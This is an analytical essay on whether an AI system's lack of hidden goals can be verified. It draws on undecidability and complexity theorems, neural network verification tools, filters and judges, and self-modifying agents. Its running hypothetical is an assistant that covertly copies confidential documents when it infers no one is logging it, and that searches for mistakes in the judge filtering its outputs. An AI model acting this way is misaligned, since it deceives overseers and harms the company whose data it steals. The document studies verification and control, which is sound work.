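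Rice's theorem doesn't apply to syntactic traits, and some of them are decidable. For instance, we can check whether a machine has exactly ten states by counting them. Fox also claims that some syntactic traits are undecidable, such as having n states and stopping on every input. His proof has a gap because it assumes that if there is an algorithm for each n, a single algorithm must work for all of them. The busy beavers show that this doesn't follow. But his claim is correct, and DRAFT proves it.

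Fox then divides each trait into two parts. A machine is in the semantic part if every machine that computes the same function also has the trait. The syntactic part contains the other machines with the trait, which have it partly because of how they compute. He proves that a trait is undecidable if neither part is empty and the syntactic part is finite. If we had an algorithm for such a trait, we could list the machines in the syntactic part as exceptions and get an algorithm for the semantic part alone, which Rice's theorem rules out. A syntactic trait can therefore be decidable only if its semantic part is empty or its syntactic part is infinite. This condition doesn't guarantee decidability, and Fox doesn't give a sufficient one.

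Fox applies these ideas to traits that people might want AI systems to have. He thinks intelligence requires some speed, because we would hardly call ChatGPT intelligent if it took a year to answer each question. He makes a similar point about morality, using the example of a self-driving bus that is carrying twenty schoolchildren towards a cliff and has less than a second to choose another course. A non-trivial trait with a time limit is always syntactic, because adding useless loops to a program can push it past the limit without changing its outputs. Fox concludes that we can't use Rice's theorem to determine whether such traits are decidable.

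He builds on the methods of Alfonseca and colleagues, and like them he considers a programmable machine that acts on the output of its program. But he defines containment differently. In his reading, they count a machine as contained if its outputs never harm humans. He agrees that this property is semantic and therefore undecidable. His own definition also requires that the machine leak no dangerous information while it computes. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it and then return a harmless answer, and anyone watching the tape could read the secret. Another machine could compute the same function without writing the secret, so containment in this sense is syntactic.

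Fox is right that the original theorem doesn't cover these traits, but he goes too far in concluding that no version of it could prevent us from deciding which machines are desirable. The reduction from the halting problem still works for his definition of containment. TEST, the program that simulates program a on input i and then copies the confidential documents, has no access to any secret until its last line. As long as the simulation reveals nothing dangerous, TEST is contained exactly when a never stops. Adding a requirement about inner workings doesn't make the requirement about outputs easier to check. Alfonseca and colleagues' proof with HaltHarm is also a direct reduction and doesn't rely on Rice's theorem.

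Fox suspects that containment is undecidable. His evidence includes five experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played a confined AI and tried to persuade a gatekeeper to release him, succeeding in three. This is evidence about how easily people can be persuaded, not about whether an algorithm can decide containment.

Traits that involve time limits can also be undecidable. Asperti's theorem applies if a trait depends only on a program's outputs and on how fast its running time grows. *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Gajser, 2013) shows that exact limits are hard to check too. An algorithm can verify that a one-tape Turing machine keeps to a given limit on inputs of length n if the limit grows more slowly than n log n, but such machines can recognise only the simple patterns that a device with a fixed amount of memory can. No such algorithm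 exists for limits that grow at least as fast as n log n and allow at least n + 1 steps. Some traits with a time limit are still decidable, such as having a built-in clock, in a standard form, that stops the machine after n² steps.

### Goals that are a matter of degree

All these theorems concern sets to which each program either belongs or doesn't. The programs with a given goal may not form such a set. An assistant might copy documents in 3 per cent of unlogged sessions, or have one component that favours copying and another that usually suppresses it. The robot in the labyrinth might prefer red ground, bright ground or anything that resembles the squares it saw in training. Fox regards defining human wishes precisely enough for a machine as a problem in its own right. He quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether an insult or a lie counts as harm, and how likely harm has to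 be before a machine should avoid an action.

The vagueness of "has a hidden goal" isn't enough to defeat the pessimistic argument. We can make the phrase precise in many ways, for example by choosing different thresholds for how often an assistant must copy documents to count as having one. Rice's theorem applies to every version that is non-trivial and depends only on behaviour.

We could also let the checker give either answer in unclear cases, as long as it answers yes for every program that clearly has a hidden goal and no for every program that clearly lacks one. The results of Baldan and colleagues imply that this is still impossible if there is one function for which every program that computes it clearly has a hidden goal, and another for which every program that computes it clearly lacks one. The two sets of programs are then "recursively inseparable", which means that no algorithm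 can answer yes for everything in the first set and no for everything in the second.

Finally, suppose that every program has a score for how strongly it has the goal, that this score depends only on its behaviour, and that scores range from 0.1 to 0.9. An algorithm that always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.4, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error. If one could, its estimate would be above 0.5 for every program that scores 0.9 and below 0.5 for every program that scores 0.1. It would then separate these two sets of programs, which no algorithm can do.

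If goals are a matter of degree, the company may only need to know roughly how often the assistant would copy documents, and under what conditions, rather than get a yes-or-no answer. The argument about scores rules out a method that gives a useful estimate for every possible program, but the company only needs a method that works for the assistants it might buy.

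## Does a theorem about all programs say anything about one trained model?

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that is right about every program, but a company that wants to install a file assistant has only one program to assess. The most common reply to the pessimists is that the theorem doesn't prevent people from proving facts about that one program.

### Proofs about particular programs

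CSER makes this point with an analogy from mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

Alfonseca and colleagues tried to block this reply by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program as a subroutine. CSER answers that engineers could build a system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that even a system with this ability would mostly run programs useful for its task. People can also carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they have reasons for choosing which ones, so we would hardly call them unpredictable in principle.

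CSER also claims, less convincingly, that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. One simple program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Nobody designed this program to be difficult, but mathematicians still don't know whether it stops for every starting number. Researchers found the five-state Turing machines that resisted analysis until 2024 by going through all the machines of that size, not by designing them to be difficult.

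The forum post *Design, Implement and Verify* accepts that Rice's theorem makes the friendliness of AI systems undecidable, but its author notices that the same reasoning seems to rule out writing any useful software. In the discussion below the post, a commenter illustrates this with a program for adding two whole numbers, which runs some unknown machine T on the side:

```
program ADD(a, b):
    run the machine T for a steps
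    if T has stopped:
        return a + b - 1
    return a + b
```

ADD is a correct adding program only if T never stops. If T stops after a billion steps, ADD still passes every test in which a is less than a billion. An algorithm that could tell for every T whether ADD really adds would solve the halting problem, so "adds two numbers" is an undecidable property. Pocket calculators work anyway because their manufacturers need only one program that adds, and they can write one that doesn't contain T. They don't have to sort all programs into adders and non-adders.

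The same freedom helps engineers who practise formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. In 2009, a team in Australia completed a proof that this code meets its specification on every input, as long as the compiler and the hardware work properly. The team had planned the proof from the start, so they avoided features of the programming language that are hard to reason about and first wrote a prototype in a language closer to mathematics. Even so, the proof was more than twenty times as long as the code.

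### Programs that nobody designed

The pessimist can reply that seL4 is the wrong comparison. Its developers had written each loop to end and knew why it would, so they could prove that it did. *Design, Implement and Verify* concludes from such cases that design, implementation and verification have to develop together, and that there is no point in verifying an "arbitrarily complex, opaque blob after the fact".

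A trained network looks like such a blob. The company that trains the file assistant receives billions of numbers, which the training algorithm kept because they scored well. A calculator's manufacturer can leave out T, but if training had put something as obscure as T into the assistant, nobody would have noticed. Proving one model safe wouldn't be enough, because developers train new models all the time. They need a procedure that tells safe models from unsafe ones, whatever training produces. A procedure for such a large range of unknown programs begins to resemble the one that Rice's theorem rules out.

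This argument uses the word "arbitrary" in two senses. In Rice's theorem, it means that the method must succeed for every program, including TEST and ADD, while in the pessimist's reply it means that the inspector doesn't know how the program works. An unlabelled program found on an old disk is arbitrary in the second sense, but it may be a simple calculator. A company's training can produce only a small part of all programs, and the company can reject any model that its procedure fails to reach a verdict on. The commenter adds that neural networks have plenty of structure for a verifier to use, and that researchers have worked out how a great deal of malware operates without help from the people who wrote it.

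The pessimist's reply therefore doesn't show that the theorem applies to trained networks, but it does give a good reason to expect that inspecting them will be difficult, because the inspector has to recover from the weights what a programmer would have known from the start. Researchers have tried this on small networks to find out how often it is possible.

### Proofs about trained networks

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained each one from different random starting weights to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one layer and about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks are right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

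There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to prove how accurate a network is by running it on all of them. This isn't feasible for larger problems, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that looks only at outputs may have to try every possible input. Gross and colleagues wanted shorter proofs, so they first worked out from the weights which algorithm the networks had learned.

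A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much each part of the input contributes to the answer. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. The network copies numbers to its output in proportion to their attention, so it usually outputs the largest. Using this structure, the team proved that if a network is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more varied sequences made up of the same numbers. The verifier then has to check only the simple sequences. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the calculation with worst-case estimates.

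| Method of proof | Operations needed | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Replace parts of the calculation with worst-case estimates | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | about 2 million | 34.9% |

These results show that it is possible to prove some things about a trained program. No one designed the algorithm in these networks, but the researchers found it, and it explained all 151 of them.

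But a bound on accuracy is much weaker than what the company needs. A proof of 95.3 per cent accuracy leaves open what the network does on about 790,000 inputs, and a hidden goal might affect only one of them. The shorter proofs also have trouble with parts of the weights that look like random noise. Each part has little effect, but if researchers don't know how the parts combine, their proof has to assume the worst combination. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues obtained a limit on the error that was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound on accuracy worthless. They expect such errors to compound as networks get more layers.

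An explanation of one network may also fail to apply to another. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports on 100 networks with one hidden layer, trained from random weights to combine rearrangements of five objects. A proof based on the researchers' explanation of the algorithm guaranteed an accuracy near 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 per cent for the rest. Many of the networks in the second group worked differently from the explanation. The commenter on *Design, Implement and Verify* had suggested that a verifier would need to answer "I don't know" only for contrived programs that don't occur in real life. Here the proof gave no useful guarantee for about half of the networks, all of which came from ordinary training. It never certified an accuracy that a network didn't have, and running every input still gave the exact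 accuracy of each network.

Some later proofs cover every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies a network that adds numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The paper gives limits on what the network's layer of neurons can output for any input. Calculating these limits takes time proportional to the number of weights.

*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) comes closer to the kind of guarantee the company wants. Its algorithm takes a trained transformer and a fixed text, and tries to prove that no further text up to a given length can change the model's next word. It calculates an upper limit on how much any added text could shift the model's scores for possible next words. If this limit is less than half the gap between the two highest scores, the top word can't change. Otherwise, the algorithm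 returns "Inconclusive". The researchers tested it on a model with a single layer, and only for added texts that were reorderings of a given string. They say the limits are too loose to be useful for models with more layers.

Researchers have made less progress with larger models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a story-writing model with 33 million weights, about 4,000 times as many as in the networks that pick the largest number. Earlier teams had to write a proof by hand for each model and task. This paper describes how to generate one automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to represent the activity in all of the first network's layers as a combination of simpler features. But the errors are so large that the method gives useful bounds only for some single layers, not for the whole model. Other researchers prove narrower guarantees. In *Certified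 Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about a transformer's attention that hold for all small changes to one particular input.

A few proofs cover infinitely many inputs. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) studies small trained components whose weights amount to a finite table. Two finite calculations on the table determine whether the component gives the right answer for inputs of every size. The paper also mentions a trained network that adds numbers of any length, with a correctness proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. AI agents wrote and reviewed this proof, and it has not been peer reviewed. If the proof holds up, it shows that one trained program adds correctly, even though ADD, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program adds two numbers, is undecidable.

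During training, that network's developers corrected the carried digit after every step, which taught it how to add as well as what the answer should be. No such proof exists for a version they corrected only after the last step. Developers can therefore follow the advice to design and verify together even when they train a network, by choosing training that makes the result easier to check. It is unknown whether they could do this for an assistant with wide-ranging abilities. They would have to know the right intermediate steps, which is easy for addition but hard for managing a company's files.

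### Building systems from proven parts

Melo and colleagues want developers to guarantee alignment through the architecture instead of checking for it afterwards. Developers would start with a finite set of models and operations that they have proved to be aligned, and build systems only by combining these. There are infinitely many combinations, and each would come with a proof that it is aligned.

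Building a system from proven parts works only if combining the parts preserves the proven property. The paper's main example is running time. One layer of a network finishes after a fixed number of steps, so any finite stack of layers does too. Safety is harder to preserve. One component might put the documents that staff request into a folder, and another might send everything in that folder to clients. Each could be harmless alone, but together they could send clients internal documents. The layers of an ordinary network are proven only to finish. Their weights still come from training, so we can know that the network halts without knowing what it will do.

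Melo and colleagues add a filter to control what the system does. The system runs the model and passes the input and output to the judge from their impossibility proof. It returns the output if the judge accepts it, and otherwise returns a dummy output that the judge accepts. The whole system is then aligned in the paper's sense whatever model it contains, so nobody has to verify the model.

For example, suppose a network rates its confidence that a picture shows a cat, and it can output values such as 1.7. If a final step changes any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, the result is always a valid probability. It may still be a very poor estimate, because the step guarantees only the range.

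The filter requires a judge that a computer can run and that captures what people want. The authors consider defining this judge the main practical difficulty. A program can easily check that a number lies between 0 and 1, but to check that an output does no harm, it would have to foresee the output's consequences. If the output is a program, a perfect judge would have to solve the harming problem of Alfonseca and colleagues. A judge can avoid this by rejecting every program it can't verify, but that makes the system less useful.

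The model must also halt, since otherwise the judge never receives an output. Developers can ensure this with a time limit. Finally, there must be an acceptable dummy output for every input, and the system must be able to find it. Doing nothing is usually acceptable for the file assistant, but a self-driving car at full speed may have no neutral option.

Even a perfect filter doesn't predict or change the model's motives. If the model is the planner, it still aims to get confidential documents to an outside server, and the filter blocks only the outputs that the judge recognises as harmful. The company can ignore that aim if the judge never makes mistakes. Otherwise the model's motives matter, because the planner would look for the judge's mistakes, whereas an honest model would run into them only by accident.

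### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita argues that restricting AI to finite systems that halt doesn't solve the problem. He accepts that an algorithm can, in principle, check any one such system. But an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that rewrites itself becomes a different system, which the earlier check doesn't cover. He therefore thinks a guarantee would have to hold for all finite configurations, and he uses a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 to show that no algorithm can provide such a guarantee.

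Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about sentences of first-order logic, such as "someone here admires everyone", which is true of some finite groups of people and false of others. No algorithm can decide, for every such sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program and input, one can write a sentence that describes a complete record of the program running on that input, from the first step to the moment it stops. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when the program stops, so the sentence's negation is true in all finite structures exactly when the program never stops.

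The difficulty is that the method has to work for every sentence. For one safety requirement and one design, the answer may be obvious. An assistant with no means of sending data won't send any, however large the computer it runs on. This part of the argument is again about arbitrary systems, because the theorem rules out a general method for all requirements and designs but doesn't rule out a proof for the company's assistant.

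Gumbau Mezquita has a separate theorem about self-modification. He represents it as a rule that turns the number of the present program into the number of its successor. He then proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change preserves its status, so that the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. The conditions are that:

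- what the successor does depends only on what the present program does, not on how it does it;
- a program that never answers is unsafe and remains so;
- at least one safe program becomes unsafe.

Preserving status is then a non-trivial semantic property, so Rice's theorem applies.

From this he concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system that we already know to be safe will still be safe after its next modification. This doesn't follow. The hard cases in the proof are programs that may already be unsafe, and knowing that the present system is safe rules these out. In his own example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the modification makes it answer at most one. Every safe program then becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about every program that was safe.

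The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers today's requests, and its successor does today what the program would have done tomorrow. Consider a program that answers today's requests immediately but tomorrow will run program a on input i before answering. This program is safe, but its successor is safe only if a stops on i, which no algorithm can decide for every a and i. Self-modification can therefore make the future safety of a certified system undecidable, but the proof depends on an arbitrary program inside the system, as it did with TEST.

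He also concludes that only systems that have stopped changing what they do can have a lasting certificate, and he calls such systems narrow. But an assistant that can rewrite everything except the filter around it could keep changing forever, and the judge would still have to approve every output. The filter would have to be out of the assistant's reach, for example on a separate computer. In discussing practical containment, Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem may not apply if developers allow only a small, fixed set of modifications, although the system then loses some of its capacity to improve itself. Developers can also stop the system after each modification and check the new version before it runs. No general method guarantees that this check will succeed, but they can keep the old version if it fails.

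He also doesn't think a second AGI could supervise the first. A supervisor able to work out everything the first might do would be just as hard to verify, and so would a third system that supervised the second. However, a supervisor doesn't have to work this out if the supervised system must supply a proof that its next action or modification is safe. Finding such a proof may take great intelligence, but a short, fixed program can check it. Gumbau Mezquita also discusses this arrangement and points out that the system couldn't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

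His results are a serious obstacle to guaranteeing in advance that a system will stay safe if it may turn itself into any program. They don't show that a system with limits on its modifications will become unsafe, or that nobody can prove it will stay safe. He agrees that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question.

### A fixed network in a loop

Most language models don't change their weights while people use them, but they still run in loops. The model produces a small piece of text, and other software adds it to the input and runs the model again until it produces an end marker. The model may never produce one, so developers limit the number of steps. An AI agent has a second loop around the first, in which software carries out the commands the model writes, stores notes for later and feeds the results back to the model. The limit on the first loop doesn't stop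 the second. Melo and colleagues point out that a judge designed for single outputs doesn't cover the behaviour of the whole agent.

Questions about the agent's behavior can be undecidable even if questions about the network alone are not. A network that reliably follows simple instructions can carry out any program if it has unlimited external memory. Whether the agent will ever copy the documents may then depend on whether a program in its notes ever stops. Even an inspector who understood the network perfectly would have no general method for predicting what it does with every possible set of notes.

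If the agent has limited memory, receives no outside input and makes no random choices, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so the question is decidable again. But Melo and colleagues note that even one megabit of memory allows 2^1,000,000 states. An agent with internet access keeps receiving new input, so the inspector would have to consider everything that might arrive.

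A proof about the network can still cover the loop if it holds for every input, because memory and tools can affect the network only through its input. If the network never writes a "send" command on any input, it won't write one in a loop either, however long the loop runs. Weaker guarantees don't carry over as well. If a network acts correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 37 per cent. The loop may also lead the network to unusual inputs, for which accuracy measured on typical inputs is no guide.

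Harm can also build up over several steps. The file assistant might compress some confidential documents, rename the archive as a photograph and later upload it to the company's website. A judge that looks at each step separately could approve all three. It would have to track the whole sequence to notice the theft.

Tools that run code make the judge's task harder. CSER is right that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines, but coding assistants already run programs they wrote themselves. These programs aren't arbitrary, because the assistant writes them for a task, but no judge can reliably classify every program it might write. The judge can still require programs to come from a restricted class, such as those with a time limit and no access to the network or confidential files.

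Memory also makes it harder to determine from the weights what a model will do. A model might copy documents only after reading a certain note that it wrote in an earlier session. Knowing whether the assistant on the company's server will ever copy documents therefore requires either its notes as well as its weights, or a proof that covers every note it could write.

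## How hard is the question for a network of fixed size?

Without the loop and the notes, the assistant is a network that reads one input of limited length, carries out a fixed number of steps and stops. A verifier can try every possible input, so the question is decidable as long as a program can judge each output.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000, or about 10^4,699, different inputs of 1,000 tokens, a length of only about two pages of English. If there were a computer for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, and each had checked a trillion inputs per second since the Big Bang, together they would have covered fewer than 10¹¹⁰ inputs, a negligible fraction of the total. For inputs of 2,000 tokens, the total is about 10^9,398.

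Nobody will ever answer the question this way. A verifier that has the weights can sometimes use a shorter proof, as Gross and colleagues did for small transformers. Whether some shortcut works for every network is a question for complexity theory.

### Building a formula out of network units

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that determining whether a ReLU network ever gives a bad output is NP-complete, even if "bad" only means that certain outputs lie within certain ranges. They presented the paper at Computer Aided Verification, a peer-reviewed conference.

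An input that leads to a bad output is a short proof of a yes answer. To show that the problem is also as hard as every other problem of this kind, Katz and colleagues turn logical formulas into networks. Each formula is a list of clauses, and each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". Finding out whether some choice of true and false makes all the clauses true at once is a standard NP-complete problem. A formula with two clauses looks like this:

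```
(p or q or r) and (not p or not q or r)
```

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not p" is 1 − p. A clause with the parts a, b and c becomes

```
1 - max(0, 1 - (a + b + c))
```

If all three parts are 0, the ReLU unit outputs 1 and the clause gets the value 0. If one or more parts are 1, the unit outputs 0 and the clause gets the value 1. The network then adds up the clause values.

Suppose the file assistant copies the confidential documents exactly when this total equals the number of clauses, which is 2 here. For p = 1, q = 1 and r = 0, the first clause gets 1 and the second gets 0, so the assistant files correctly. For p = 1, q = 0 and r = 0, both clauses get 1, so the assistant copies the documents. An input makes the assistant copy the documents exactly when the same values make the formula true. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore be used to decide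 quickly whether any such formula can be made true, and also to solve the guest-list problem quickly for any list with quarrelling guests.

The proof must also exclude fractions, which a network can take as inputs. If p, q and r are all ½, the parts of every clause add up to 1½ and every clause gets the value 1, so the assistant would copy the documents for any formula, even one that contradicts itself. To exclude such inputs, Katz and colleagues add units that compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for each input x, where ε is a very small number, and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this condition still allows x = ½, which gives 0. Requiring the result to be exactly ε leaves only x = 0 and x = 1, which completes the proof.

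Developers usually want to know the opposite, whether the network is safe on every input, and that question is coNP-complete.

### Transformers with inputs of any length

A more recent result seems much worse for verifiers. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove that even simple questions about one idealised kind of transformer are EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists have proved that no method is fast on every instance of an EXPSPACE-complete problem, whereas they only suspect this for NP-complete problems. Bergsträßer and colleagues presented the peer-reviewed paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

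Each position in the text attends only to the position with the highest score, and a fixed rule breaks ties in favour of the leftmost or the rightmost. The transformer either accepts or rejects each text. One question is whether it accepts any text at all, and another is whether two transformers accept exactly the same texts. If accepting a text stands for copying the documents, the first question is whether the assistant ever steals them.

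The hard instances rely on counting. A small transformer can check that a text has the form 0000a#0001b#0010a# and so on up to 1111, because at each # it can attend to the previous # and compare the two binary numbers. The shortest text it accepts has 16 blocks. If the numbers have N digits instead of four, the shortest accepted text has 2ᴺ blocks, while the transformer grows only moderately with N.

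Bergsträßer and colleagues then place many of these texts one after another, like the rows of a table. Each position can attend to the latest earlier position with the same number, which is the cell directly above it. This lets the transformer check a complete record of a computer's run, in which each row shows the memory at one step. The transformer accepts at least one text exactly when the computer's run ends successfully. In one family of examples, the computer has about 2ᴺ cells of memory and counts through every number that fits in them, so the shortest text the transformer accepts has at least 2^(2ᴺ) symbols. For N = 10, this is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

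The transformer in these examples has a fixed size, but the proof puts no limit on the length of its input and uses texts too long for anyone to give an assistant. If the input is limited to 1,000 tokens, the record of a long run no longer fits. Any bad input is then short enough to serve as a proof that one exists, so the question is no harder than an NP-complete one. The EXPSPACE result therefore applies to models whose input can grow without limit.

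The difficulty also depends on how attention works. If every layer attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties in favour of the leftmost one, the first question becomes easier, though the best method in the paper still needs exponentially long proofs. The paper leaves ordinary attention to future work and suggests looking for classes of transformers that can't encode such large counters. It is also an open question whether training ever produces transformers like those in the proof.

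### Yao's claim about perfect safety

In *The Alignment Trap*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Yao (2025) applies complexity theory directly to alignment and claims that verifying whether an AI system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. Yao used language models to help develop the proofs, and a formal computer check of the main theorems was still in progress when the preprint appeared.

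The proof starts from a logical formula with m variables. Yao defines a system whose input assigns a value to each variable. The system acts safely if those values make the formula true and unsafely otherwise, so it is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables. A verifier for perfect safety would therefore decide whether the formula is always true, which is a standard coNP-complete problem.

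To make sure that such a system exists, Yao assumes that the architecture can produce any pattern of yes and no answers on m inputs. But a formula with m variables has 2ᵐ inputs, not m. If there were really only m inputs, a verifier could try them all in no time. The theorem needs a different assumption, which is that for any formula the architecture can provide a network not much larger than the formula. ReLU networks meet this condition, as the construction by Katz and colleagues shows. Yao's theorem is therefore correct for them, but it adds little to the 2017 result, since it asks the same question the other way round. (Yao makes a similar claim for very small error rates.)

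Yao also concludes that no one could verify a complex AI system within the lifetime of the universe. This doesn't follow, because a coNP-complete problem can have any number of easy instances, including large ones. If a network with a trillion weights can act on the world only through an output that its last layer fixes at "do nothing", one can quickly verify its safety by checking that layer.

### Are trained networks among the hard cases?

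Companies solve large NP-complete problems every day. Chip makers use programs called SAT solvers to check circuit designs, and software distributors use them to find out which versions of their packages work together. These solvers can often handle formulas with millions of variables, but they can fail on a random formula with fewer than a thousand variables if it has about 4.3 clauses per variable. A random formula with far fewer clauses has so many solutions that a solver soon finds one. Formulas from industry are easier than their size suggests because engineers built the circuits and packages in parts, and fixing the values of a few variables often determines many others.

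Yao argues that this comparison is falsely reassuring. A capable system with the wrong aims would search for situations in which its safeguards fail, so developers have to plan for the worst case. It might also behave well in every test and then behave badly after release, and one failure might be irreversible.

These are good reasons to want a guarantee that covers every input. But in a theorem about NP-completeness or coNP-completeness, "worst case" refers to the network that is hardest to verify, not to the input on which a given network behaves worst. Once a verifier has proved that a particular network is safe on every input, no amount of searching by the network will turn up an input on which it behaves dangerously. Yao would have to show that capable or deceptive systems tend to be the ones whose weights are hard to check. Cryptographers know how to build such networks deliberately,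 but the theorem doesn't show that training produces them.

ReLU networks are hard to check because each unit can be either active, when it passes on its sum, or inactive, when it outputs 0. Once we fix which units are active, the network is a linear function, and the standard simplex algorithm quickly finds out whether it can give a bad output. But a network with n units has 2ⁿ such combinations. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a solver that treats every unit as an either-or choice may go through all of them, and this approach doesn't scale to large networks.

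Katz and colleagues developed an algorithm, also called Reluplex, that puts off these choices for as long as possible. It lets some units temporarily have wrong values, corrects them one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only if the corrections keep failing. They tested it on 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer.

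Reluplex proved several properties of these networks, including that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away and never does so when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. The algorithm could ignore many of the units during its search. The problem is still NP-complete, and the success depended on how these particular networks behaved in the regions of interest.

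### What verification tools can do now

Researchers have compared neural network verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. In the sixth, seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A seventh was announced for July 2026 in Lisbon (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits for one set may total at most six hours. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it gives no answer.

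The organisers usually don't know the right answer. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits for the values in each layer, given a range of inputs, instead of going through the combinations one by one. It uses each layer's limits to calculate the next layer's. If the limits on the final outputs exclude everything bad, the property holds for the whole range. If they are too loose, the tool splits the problem, for example by treating a unit as active in one half and inactive in the other, and calculates tighter limits for each half. In the worst case the number of splits grows exponentially, but tight limits let the tool discard most cases early.

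The properties come in two main kinds. Safety constraints require that inputs in a certain range never lead to certain outputs, as with the aircraft. Local robustness means that a small change to a given input doesn't change the answer. For example, a picture of a stop sign is still classified as a stop sign when each pixel is slightly lighter or darker. One of the larger networks in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and at least four of the seven tools were entered for the problems that use it. The competition still includes the aircraft networks.

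A local robustness proof for VGG-16 applies to a network with far more weights than the aircraft networks, but it covers a much smaller part of the possible inputs. It guarantees the right answer only for inputs close to one picture. A similar proof for the file assistant would show that it handles a request correctly when someone changes the wording slightly. The proof would not rule out a hidden goal that depends on a very different input, such as a message that the log is off.

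The tools α,β-CROWN and PyRAT can process transformers, but Bergsträßer and colleagues consider verifying transformers still largely out of reach in practice. The largest language models also have thousands of times as many weights as VGG-16. NNV, one of the competing tools, includes a method that handles large networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Current tools are therefore far from being able to prove that a language model never betrays its users. The immediate reasons are the number of weights, the range of possible inputs and the looseness of the limits. Better tools might overcome these difficulties for some models, but nobody knows for how many. The complexity results don't explain why current tools fail, because they apply equally to the aircraft networks, which the tools can verify.

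### How a recent position paper uses these results

The position paper *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) supports its claim that alignment isn't solvable by citing theorems from Katz, Bergsträßer, Agarwal and Yao, along with the older result that verifying arbitrary programs is undecidable. Großmann concedes that all these results concern the worst case, and that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify. Großmann still thinks the results make it unlikely that anyone will find a general procedure for certifying alignment under open-ended conditions.

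Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, which makes the paper's conclusion much weaker than its title. A company installing one assistant doesn't need a general procedure.

Großmann also makes arguments that don't depend on complexity. Monitors can miss harmful actions, for example, and training rewards a model for an imperfect measure of what people want. These arguments may be right even if verification turns out to be easy for most trained models. Faster computers would also not remove the obstacle that the paper describes in defining alignment.

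### Writing "no hidden goal" as a condition

A verifier checks a network against a requirement. Katz and colleagues could write their requirements as ranges of numbers, because the aircraft networks receive distances, speeds and directions and return a score for each possible manoeuvre. To verify that the file assistant has no hidden goal, someone must first define "no hidden goal" in a form that a program can check.

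One approach is to forbid the harm directly by requiring that the assistant never write a command that sends a file to an outside address. A program can check this, but the requirement would also stop the assistant from sending an invoice to a client. An exception for approved addresses would let the assistant deliberately send a client the wrong files.

We could also try to describe the concealment by requiring that, in the version of the assistant that receives requests as twenty-bit codes, the output stay the same when only the part of the code about the log changes. A verifier can give two copies of the network the same request, one with the log on and the other with it off, and look for a difference in their outputs. The planner, which copies documents when it computes that nobody will notice, would fail this test.

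A language model has no single signal for whether anyone is watching. It might infer that no one is from a timestamp of three in the morning, an email about a broken server or the absence of a warning it usually gets. To write the condition, we would need a program that recognises all pairs of texts that differ only in whether anyone is watching. An honest assistant would also fail the test if a user asked it whether the log was on, because the right answer depends on the log. The planner would pass, despite still having its aim, if it wrongly computed that a second log was always running.

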